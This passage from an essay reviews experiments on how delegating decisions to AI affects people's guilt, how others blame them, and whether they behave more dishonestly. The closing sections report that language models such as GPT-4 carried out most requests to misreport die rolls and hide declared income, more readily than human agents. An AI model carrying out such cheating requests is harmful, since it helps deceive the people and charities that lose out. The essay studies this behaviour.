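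The 0.76-point difference has the same problem. Participants chose whether to delegate, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible chose to delegate. The averages for all participants, whether or not they delegated, are a fairer test of the AI's effect because chance determined which delegate each person was offered, and those averages are practically identical.

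Most people also declined the comfort of delegating. About seven in ten of those who could give a real decision to the AI kept it, even though handing it over took one click.

### Convenient beliefs about AI

People who want to hand a decision to software have a reason to believe that it decides well. To test whether people adopt such beliefs because they are convenient, Hüholt and Szech asked participants how well an AI could make moral decisions. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Participants with real stakes had no more information about the AI than the others, so Hüholt and Szech conclude that some of them had talked themselves into trusting it.

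Participants with real stakes and an AI on offer also rated AI slightly higher on its capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt (1.83 against 1.70), but no higher on its capacity to think and plan. This makes self-serving belief a more likely explanation than trust in the researchers. People might reasonably assume that researchers wouldn't let a bad system spend real money, but that would lead them to expect better planning rather than more feeling. The shift was small, though, and even the higher average fell below the middle of the scale. Those who delegated to the AI rated its moral ability about a point higher than those who turned it down, but that could simply mean that people who trust AI delegate to it.

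People also seem to judge a machine differently depending on whether they or someone else did wrong. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 Americans to imagine a self-driving Tesla that belonged either to them or to someone called Alex. In one scenario the owner chose an "Assertive" driving profile and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants judged themselves a little less harshly than Alex (−32.6 against −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50) and credited the car with more of a mind when it was their own (3.9 out of 7 against 3.5). Dong and Bocian used perceived mind as a stand-in for the car's responsibility, reasoning that people hold a machine more responsible the more capable it seems. They didn't ask directly how responsible the car was.

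Their next study varied whether the AI approved of a selfish choice. Participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had consulted an AI adviser named Delphi and then kept $8 out of $10, leaving a partner $2. If Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves much more leniently than Riley (−11.6 against −20.8). If Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than Riley (−18.2 against −12.9). The AI's approval worked as an excuse, mainly for oneself, and its disapproval seemed to remove that excuse. Software that warned the caseworker about unexplained gaps might therefore leave her less comfortable than having no software, although nobody in this study compared themselves with someone who had received no advice.

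These were imagined wrongs, and no version had a human adviser. A friend who said the split was fine might have been just as good an excuse. In a smaller study by Dong and Bocian, participants favoured people of their own gender when Delphi had approved a selfish choice but not when no AI was involved. This suggests that the AI's approval had an effect, but it doesn't show that a person's approval would have had less effect.

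People hold convenient beliefs longer if they don't examine them. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, studied whether people who had seen an AI make a moral decision would look at an explanation of it. Most did, but those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, especially if the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement. Even if an office provided an explanation for every score, some of the staff who most needed to read it could choose not to.

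### When only one option is left

All these participants could overrule or ignore the machine, but *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which the machine took options away. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in flight. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to pick an action, such as flying higher or landing at once. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participants did. They then said how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

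Drone overseers given a single action felt less responsible than those given two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so the AI could remove most of the options without measurably reducing it. Accuracy also improved only when one action was left, which means the drone became safer only under the interface that made its overseers feel less responsible.

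*Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports other results from the same experiment. People with one action felt less autonomous than the other groups, and this difference grew as the flights went on. They found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did, but also less meaningful than people with two or six did. People don't necessarily welcome this kind of relief. *Give Me a Choice* also cites a case study of loan officers whose job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to regain their influence.

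Nobody could have saved the drone on that last flight, so the people with one action were right to feel relieved. The people with more buttons misjudged their position, because having a choice made them feel responsible for a crash that none of the buttons would have prevented.

An employer could exploit this. *Don't blame me* warns that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices", which look like options but change nothing. Adding a second button could lead an overseer to accept blame for a failure she had no power to stop. She would then be in a moral crumple zone and believe the blame was fair. In the drone experiment, people could technically refuse every action on the screen, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and refusing would not have saved the drone.

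Participants with one action also didn't shift the blame to the system's developer, whose rating stayed about the same in every group. The overseers' share of responsibility fell and the developer's didn't grow, which fits the view that responsibility isn't a fixed sum.

The experiment shows what happens when people lose their last real choice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an AI taking that choice away. It had no group in which a human supervisor or a rule book removed the options, and either might have had the same effect. The damage was also simulated, so nobody had a real crash to feel responsible for.

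In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision and rated how responsible the human was. Their rating fell from 5.56 out of 7 to 4.44 and then 3.87 as the AI's role grew. But the scenarios also gave the human less authority at each stage, so participants were partly repeating what they had read.

### Responsibility and guilt

People can feel less responsible without feeling any less guilty. In Jena, Kirchkamp and Strobel also asked the dictators how guilty they would feel if the uneven split took effect. On a 100-point scale, dictators who decided alone expected to feel 5 points guiltier than those with a human partner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Expected guilt differed by about 1 point between dictators with a computer partner and those with a human one.

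Having a partner lowered felt responsibility by 14 points but had no clear effect on guilt. If that is typical, it is a problem for the earlier model of the caseworker, which assumes that guilt falls in proportion to felt responsibility. She might feel only half responsible and still feel nearly as bad about the family. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference in guilt could plausibly be as large as 16 points. The dictators also predicted their guilt before they knew the result, and they might have felt differently afterwards.

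More recently, *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* examined how people feel once they see the consequences of a decision. In its experiments, either the participant or a partner chose a lottery that could turn out badly for the partner. When it did, participants were less happy if they had made the choice than if the partner had. They were also slightly less happy when they had to choose, whatever the outcome. This suggests that handing over a decision can bring relief both from guilt after a bad result and from having to decide.

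The partners in those experiments were people, so the experiments don't show whether letting a machine choose would bring the same relief. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* does involve machines, but it measured how prone people generally are to guilt and shame, not whether they felt less guilty after delegating.

### What a machine adds to having a partner

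A machine's presence alone doesn't bring people comfort. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss in which people had to stop a growing shape before they lost points. Participants felt less in control of the result when Bobby, a smiling artificial partner, could also stop the shape than when they worked alone. When Bobby could only watch, they felt as much in control as they did alone.

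Feeling in control of a few points is very different from feeling responsible for a family's income, so the finding may not apply to a caseworker. If it does, whether her software can act without her matters more than whether it looks human. She would get more comfort from a system that stops payments at midnight unless she objects than from one that only shows her a score.

Even her own account of that comfort might be incomplete. Participants who worked with an active Bobby judged the interval between their action and its result to be shorter, which psychologists often treat as an unconscious sign of feeling more in control. Darley and Latané's students also couldn't say how other people had affected them, so there is some reason not to rely entirely on questionnaires.

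People can take advice and still feel that a decision is their own. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had followed an AI's reasoning on a moral question described it as a guide and the decision as theirs. One of them said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Another participant, who had followed a group of people, found it pleasant to be moving in the same direction as society. A risk score can hardly give people that feeling, so human partners may be more comforting than machines in this respect.

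Only the Jena and donation experiments compare machines with people directly, and neither gives good evidence that a machine relieves an individual of more responsibility than another person would. The clearest difference is that more people delegate to a machine. In Study 2 of the donation experiments, about 28% of people handed the decision to an AI when they could, and about 18% handed it to a person. Machines could therefore give moral comfort to more people without giving each of them more of it. A caseworker might be embarrassed to ask a colleague to decide about the family for her, but she can consult the software without asking anyone and tell herself that its decision is the best one.

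Some participants in the donation experiments chose the AI because they believed it would decide better than a human. There was little basis for this belief, since the AI was a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained to imitate participants who made the decision themselves.

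## Do others blame them less?

Software that gives a caseworker little comfort might still protect her if the family and the newspapers blame her less. Companies have tried this defence. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices rose at Lufthansa, its biggest domestic rival. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for responding to a spike in demand. The president of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier and colleagues opened an early version of their paper with this episode, and ran an experiment to test whether algorithms can shield people from blame.

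### Blame for delegating to a machine

The researchers gave 149 participants at a German university ten picture puzzles to solve in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The computer picked one of those answers at random, and if it was correct, a third person received extra money. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

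Each participant also judged the person whose choice affected them, and could raise or lower that person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Participants set an amount for every possible case before they knew which one had happened.

| Whose answer counted | Average reward if it was right | Average reward if it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant's own (human delegate on offer) | 20.28 | 7.29 |
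| A human delegate's | 20.94 | 8.26 |
| The participant's own (algorithm on offer) | 23.78 | 8.53 |
| The algorithm's | 27.00 | 12.96 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). With a human delegate, the gap was only 0.97 units (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

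The results don't establish that conclusion, because one gap can be statistically significant and the other not without the two gaps being reliably different. The difference between them is about 3.5 units, or 35 cents. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of 5 units within each group, but comparing the groups takes more people. Those who used the algorithm also received 3.22 units more after a right answer (p = 0.106), so the judges may have been slightly more generous to them regardless of the outcome.

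On average, participants rewarded even the failures, so "punishment" here means a smaller bonus. The researchers wrote in the 2021 preprint that delegating to machines rids people of guilt, but in the published paper they wrote about punishment instead. The later wording is better, because they measured what participants paid one another and never asked the delegators how guilty they felt. The study is therefore weaker evidence that machines ease people's consciences than the preprint suggested.

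The delegators don't seem to have expected any leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56.2% did, compared with 46.1% of those who could delegate to a person, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues find this reassuring but worry that companies could exploit the leniency once it became widely known.

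If people really do blame delegators less for choosing the algorithm than for choosing a person, that leniency is unwarranted. The algorithm was exactly as accurate as a human delegate, and participants knew how often it failed.

### The general and the pilot

A machine can also increase the blame on the person who sends it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) turned Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions. They rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

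In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot. The gap was widest in Germany, at 1.22 standard deviations, and narrowest in the United States, at 0.62. But contrary to Sparrow's expectation, they didn't find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. The AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near the middle in Japan. Participants rated the general 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI instead of the human pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the human team and the mixed team didn't differ significantly.

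Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse a superior who works with an autonomous system, and they see their results as consistent with those of Feier and colleagues. But their participants held the general more responsible when he worked with an AI than when he worked with a human pilot. The general working with the AI was held less responsible only in comparison with the human pilot, who dropped the bomb himself. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* also found that people held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

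The two experiments may still be compatible, because their human delegates behaved so differently. Woods committed a war crime, so participants had an obvious person to blame other than the general. The human delegate in Germany only got a puzzle wrong. Perhaps a machine deflects blame better than a colleague who makes an honest mistake, but worse than one who does something wicked. Bartling and Fischbacher's game fits this pattern, since a delegate who chose the unfair split drew more punishment away from the delegator than a die did. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the software in the benefits office would deflect more blame than most of the colleagues it replaces, since their mistakes would mostly have been honest ones.

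### The retribution gap

Six years before he defended some responsibility gaps, Danaher described a danger they create. If Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm machines do, people who see that harm will still want to punish somebody. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

Kneer and Christen describe several ways this could go wrong. People might punish a programmer or owner who had taken every reasonable precaution. They might also blame the machine and let a careless owner go free, and a manufacturer could deliberately encourage this. If people's desire to punish goes unsatisfied often enough, they may lose trust in the law. They might instead get used to machines doing harm that nobody is punished for, and stop demanding punishment even when somebody deserves it.

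After the Uber crash in Tempe, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the death. Feier and colleagues suggest that a retribution gap could explain this behavior. It could also have come from ordinary hostility to the cars, or from anger at Uber, which was a suitable target for blame.

The experiment with the general gives the idea some support, because participants wanted to hold somebody responsible even when an AI flew the plane. But they rated only responsibility, not whether they wanted anyone punished. Their answers show a gap only if the general didn't deserve the extra responsibility. Sparrow would say he didn't, but on Nyholm's supervision model, participants may have got it about right. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld, whom Feier and colleagues cite, replies to Danaher that a desire for retribution can't justify punishing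 anyone for what a machine did, so people should learn to control the desire.

### Assistants, programmers and sellers

Machines that only give warnings can also affect blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant, which communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, when the assistant was active than when it was inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant.

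Participants gave the assistant more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when there was no crash than when there was one, which put it roughly level with the driver's. Participants gave it this credit even though they described it as a tool, and whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference.

In a follow-up study, 194 people read about the crash with an ordinary warning device instead of an AI. When this device was active, participants rated it 14 points less responsible, whereas the AI's rating had risen by 47 points. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility moves away from the driver only when AI is involved. But the driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was active, and given the margins of error, that may be no different from the 28-point fall with the AI. The puzzle experiment had the same statistical problem. Calling a device "AI"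 clearly changes how people judge the device, but it may not make them much more lenient toward its user.

In *Capable but Amoral*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) asked 428 people to judge the experts they had just worked with while operating drones in a simulation. Some participants had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that this might kill people below. Others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Everyone made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. For some participants the expert gave advice, and for others the expert decided unless the participant vetoed the decision.

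Participants gave the human expert 4.39 out of 7 for moral responsibility and the AI only 2.64. They gave the AI's programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. The ratings of the human expert and the AI did not differ significantly by whether they advised or decided. Participants also held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the human or the AI, but they had been told in training that they were ultimately responsible in every case.

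Tolmeijer and colleagues describe part of the responsibility as shifting from the AI to its programmer and seller. That may be so, but they didn't ask about anyone who had trained or employed the human expert, and participants might have given those people about 3.7 as well. The ratings also show that people don't always treat responsibility as a fixed sum to be divided. The AI, its programmer and its seller received 10.14 points in total, more than twice as many as the human expert, yet participants didn't rate their own responsibility any lower.

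The rating of the software's seller is the most interesting for the caseworker, because a family that blames the seller may blame her just as much as before.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. An operator who takes too much blame instead protects the machine's reputation for working properly and the reputations of the people who designed and managed it.

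One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly inexperienced pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

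The design of the plane made this mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the problem, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

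The official French report described a combination of causes, including the frozen sensors, the way the system gave feedback, and the crew's training. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and was replacing the sensors. Elish adds that long hours of monitoring an autopilot make pilots worse at flying by hand, which this crew suddenly had to do.

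The rules also directed blame towards the pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the human a set amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can have failed under these rules.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). "Solely" may be an overcorrection, since a pilot did pull the nose up. But the ruling suggests that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, though this one protected the companies for years,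 including when the public was paying the most attention.

Elish doesn't think every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. The only sign its operators had of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "Computer Mistake". Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

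This happened quickly after the Uber crash. Websites and television channels repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver looking down and then gasping. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide and federal investigators considered her own failure the main cause. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

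The safety driver is a less clear example than the pilots, because the driver deserved at least some of the blame. But once people have found someone who plainly did something wrong, they may stop looking for anyone else who was at fault.

Elish chose famous accidents in which the press had blamed the operators, so her cases can't show how common this is.

### Blame for drivers who share control

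Experiments with ordinary people give a better idea of how common it is. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the other swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver that made the mistake, and blamed it about as much when it was the human (53 points) as when it was the machine (50).

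In other stories, both drivers were at fault because the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the other failed to step in. People blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. A machine in the main role received a blame score of 57 if a human had failed to correct it, but 68 if a second machine had. Having a human also at fault seemed to make people more forgiving of the machine. In a further study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, this difference disappeared.

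Awad and colleagues compare these results with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which neither the autopilot nor the driver braked. A rumour quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

This research is consistent with that of Longin and colleagues, whose driver got less blame when an AI was active, because the comparisons are different. People can blame a driver less when the AI is active than when it is inactive, and still blame the driver more than the machine. Neither comparison shows how much blame the driver deserved.

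Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, addressed that question more directly by asking whether the driver could have prevented the crash. Their 250 participants read about a car that drives itself well for a long time and then suddenly signals the driver to take over, but the driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Some drivers had been paying attention, some had been looking for a podcast or reading the news, and others had let their minds wander to dinner or holiday plans.

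Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't blame them any less or shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They judged drivers whose minds had wandered about as harshly as drivers who had deliberately searched for a podcast.

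Blaming the podcast listener is reasonable because that driver chose to stop watching the road. Equal blame is harder to justify for a driver whose mind drifted, since supervising a machine for long periods tends to make people lose focus. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people blamed the car or its maker more when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to take over. People seem to consider whether the driver could take over and pay less attention to whether doing so would have helped.

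### The nurse, the IT staff and the board

Most of these studies asked about one or two people, but an organisation contains many more. The 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments about a hospital where an AI tool called Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

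In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise Astra's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants judged her almost identically in the first two arrangements. Removing her control changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large change. The ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by more than 0.73 standard deviations, while Astra's stayed about the same. This would fit blame moving from the nurse to the people above her when she had no control.

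If people judge the caseworker at the benefits office as they judged the nurse, they will blame her about equally whether she has to confirm each stop or can only object to it. An office could therefore greatly reduce her practical influence before outsiders began to excuse her.

The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had designed its system. A well-designed system had to respond to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to someone who understood what it could and couldn't do. When the system didn't meet these requirements, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible.

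### Closeness, rank and visibility

The nurse and the safety driver were both close to the harmful act, or at least to a chance to stop it, but in the puzzle experiment a delegator's part ended before the delegate's answer failed. Closeness is a reasonable clue to who had control, which may be why people rely on it. It misleads them when someone close to the act can do very little, like a caseworker with ninety seconds per file, or when someone far away has power over the outcome, like the manager who set the threshold months earlier.

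Higher rank doesn't reliably protect people from blame. In one experiment, participants blamed a general more when he had sent an AI, and in another they blamed a board more when its system was badly designed. But participants in both experiments had read a story describing the senior people and what they had done. A newspaper reader may see only the name at the bottom of a letter or a video of a driver's face.

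This is why visibility may matter so much, although the evidence comes from Elish's cases. None of the experiments compared readers who knew about the senior people with readers who didn't. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving everyone the story of the stopped payments and telling only half of them about the manager's threshold. The existing experiments also differ too much to isolate a single cause, since their stakes range from a few euros to deaths, and most ask about imaginary people.

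If visibility does matter, the manager is the person in the benefits office most likely to get too little blame, because a journalist would find the caseworker and her supervisor first. Publishing the history of the threshold would probably bring some blame to the manager and the department. Judging by the hospital experiment, though, people would still blame the caseworker almost as much.

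## Do people behave worse?

Comfort and leniency matter much to the family only if people in the benefits office behave worse with software than without it. The case for regulation also depends on this. Most experiments on the question use small sums of money, because researchers can easily count how much someone lied about or kept.

People could behave worse with a machine because its involvement makes them feel less guilty (guilt relief), or because they can ask for something bad in words vague enough to deny that they meant it (deniability). Or they may behave no worse than before, but the machine carries out requests that a person would have refused (compliance). These explanations are easy to confuse in a single experiment. Deniability often relieves guilt too, but someone who only wants to fool an auditor can use it without feeling any less guilty.

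### Asking a machine to lie

For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Many of these used a die-roll task, in which participants watched ten rolls on a screen and reported each number. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents for a six, and nothing stopped them from lying. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant who reported honestly earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

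In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, and those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways. In the second, which had 801 participants, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
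| --- | --- | --- |
| They reported each roll themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| They wrote rules for what the machine should report after each number | Every rule matched the number | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | Choosing the set with only true reports | About 50% |
| They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |
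| They wrote an instruction in plain language | Intending only true reports | About 75% |

The figures for machines in the first four rows cover both experiments, and the results were similar whether people had to delegate or chose to. The 75% figure for plain-language instructions is based on what participants said they had intended. Outside raters who read the instructions judged only 60% of them honest.

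The figure for the dial partly reflects how the researchers scored it. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But people weren't setting it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as they could, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the total points reported.

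The fall from 95% to 75% is smaller but harder to explain. Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a one can't claim to have been vague, and Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected these participants to cheat more. Compliance can't explain it either, because the table shows what people asked for. Guilt relief is plausible, since writing a rule may feel less like lying than reporting a false number does. But filling in a list of rules is also a different task from reporting a number you have just seen, and people might have treated it more like a puzzle.

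About half of the participants delegated, whichever way they had to instruct the machine. If people were eager for moral relief, we would expect more of them to have delegated when they could use the dial. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that the team had expected people to delegate willingly so that they could profit without the full moral burden. In the later experiments, where people gave instructions in plain language, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Most people in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments also kept the decision for themselves.

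### The words on the dial

The dial takes less effort than a list of rules, and it also hides what the machine will do and describes lying as "profit". Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested the effects of the last two differences independently. All 788 participants used the same kind of dial. Half could first preview what the machine would report at each setting. Separately, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", while the others had the original labels.

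The preview made no clear difference to how dishonest a setting people chose. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (as dishonest as possible), the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it. People did use the preview. Those who had it tried out more than seven settings on average, compared with about three for the others, and were better at predicting what the machine would earn them.

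Replacing the original labels with blunt ones lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The most common choice changed from the most dishonest setting, picked by 31% of people, to the fully honest one, picked by 30%. With the blunt labels, 20% still chose to "maximize cheating".

So the deniability that mattered was about what people were asking for. Participants with the preview couldn't claim not to know about the false reports, but they could still tell themselves they had asked only for profit. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement includes this kind of euphemism. A dial in the benefits office could be labelled from "recover less" to "recover more", or from "stop few honest families' payments" to "stop many", and both pairs of labels might be accurate.

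Some participants may not have thought they were doing anything wrong. People rated a high setting as more morally permissible when the dial mentioned only accuracy and profit, and in a paid online study they might reasonably have thought they were meant to maximise profit. They reported little guilt whichever labels the dial had. Because everyone in this experiment delegated, it can't show whether delegating removed their guilt or whether they would have felt none over a few cents anyway.

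People might also delegate to avoid blame from others. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) let people hand their decisions in several economic games to an AI, and varied whether the other players could find out. If people had mainly wanted something to blame, they should have delegated more when others could see it, because others can't blame the AI if they don't know it was used. They delegated slightly less, in 38% of decisions when it was visible and 42% when it was hidden. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people may have expected visible delegation to go badly for them.

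### Who carries out the request

The results so far concern what people ask for. To test how agents respond, Köbis and colleagues gave plain-language instructions to 975 human agents and to the language model GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the person instructing them wanted, so refusing to cheat usually cost them money.

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions in more than 96% of cases. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. The researchers also swapped some instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people. The difference remained, so it came from the agents and not from how participants worded the instructions.

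Participants didn't clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. By their own account, 55 of the 390 asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. At the rates above, human agents would have carried out about 23 of those requests and GPT-4 about 51. More than twice as many lies would have been told with GPT-4, even though the people making the requests were no more dishonest.

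The swap isolates compliance well. Comparing requests to people with requests to machines is less conclusive, because the same participants wrote both and may have wanted to be consistent. They had also watched videos showing what honest and dishonest reporting looked like for each kind of agent. Outside a laboratory, a manager might hesitate to ask her staff to stop payments on flimsy grounds, because one of them could refuse or complain to a newspaper. She might then be more willing to ask software, because she expects it to comply.

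A second version of the experiment used taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and outside raters couldn't see it in the instructions. When told to hide all the income, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

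Other models also complied with requests to cheat. In a further die-roll test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then tried adding warnings. A general reminder about honesty had little effect except on GPT-4. An outright ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction, worked best, and all four models then usually refused. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to those offices use now. Specific bans may still work better than general reminders, but someone would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it.

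If the manager at the benefits office told the caseworker to stop the payments of anyone with a gap in their income, she might refuse, as more than half of the human agents did when told to cheat fully. Software that follows the same order removes that possible refusal, even if neither the manager nor the caseworker feels any less guilty.

People can also get what they want by choosing the right agent. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which used only human agents, people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose one who would give away the least.

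### Paying for an agent

Tontrup and Sprigman came closer to testing guilt relief on its own. Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT if they were willing to spend much longer on the experiment. The AI carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code they needed to get paid. The control condition was the same, except that an ordinary computer program that didn't seem to be an agent replaced the AI.

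About 35% of participants involved the AI, and they transferred significantly less money than those who didn't. Vague instructions probably don't explain the difference, because the AI's job was to deliver a payment. Compliance probably doesn't either, because participants were giving away their own money and didn't need help to keep it.

Tontrup and Sprigman's best evidence for guilt relief is that prosocial people, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve the AI than "proself" people, who would normally give less. This would be odd if the AI appealed mainly to greedy people. Guilt relief would explain it, because only someone who would feel guilty about keeping $9 has a reason to spend extra time relieving that guilt. Similarly, in the earlier calculation of the caseworker's guilt, a fall in felt responsibility is worth more to a person whose full guilt is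 higher.

This also helps answer the objection that participants who chose to involve the AI may simply have been stingier. Prosocial people were overrepresented among them, so without the AI they should have given more on average. The objection still has some force, because a generous person who wanted the money that day may have been especially likely to choose the AI. Prosocial people might also be more patient with a slow procedure, or more curious about ChatGPT. The ordinary program helps rule out patience, but it does less to rule out curiosity, since a chatbot is more interesting than a program that passes on a code.

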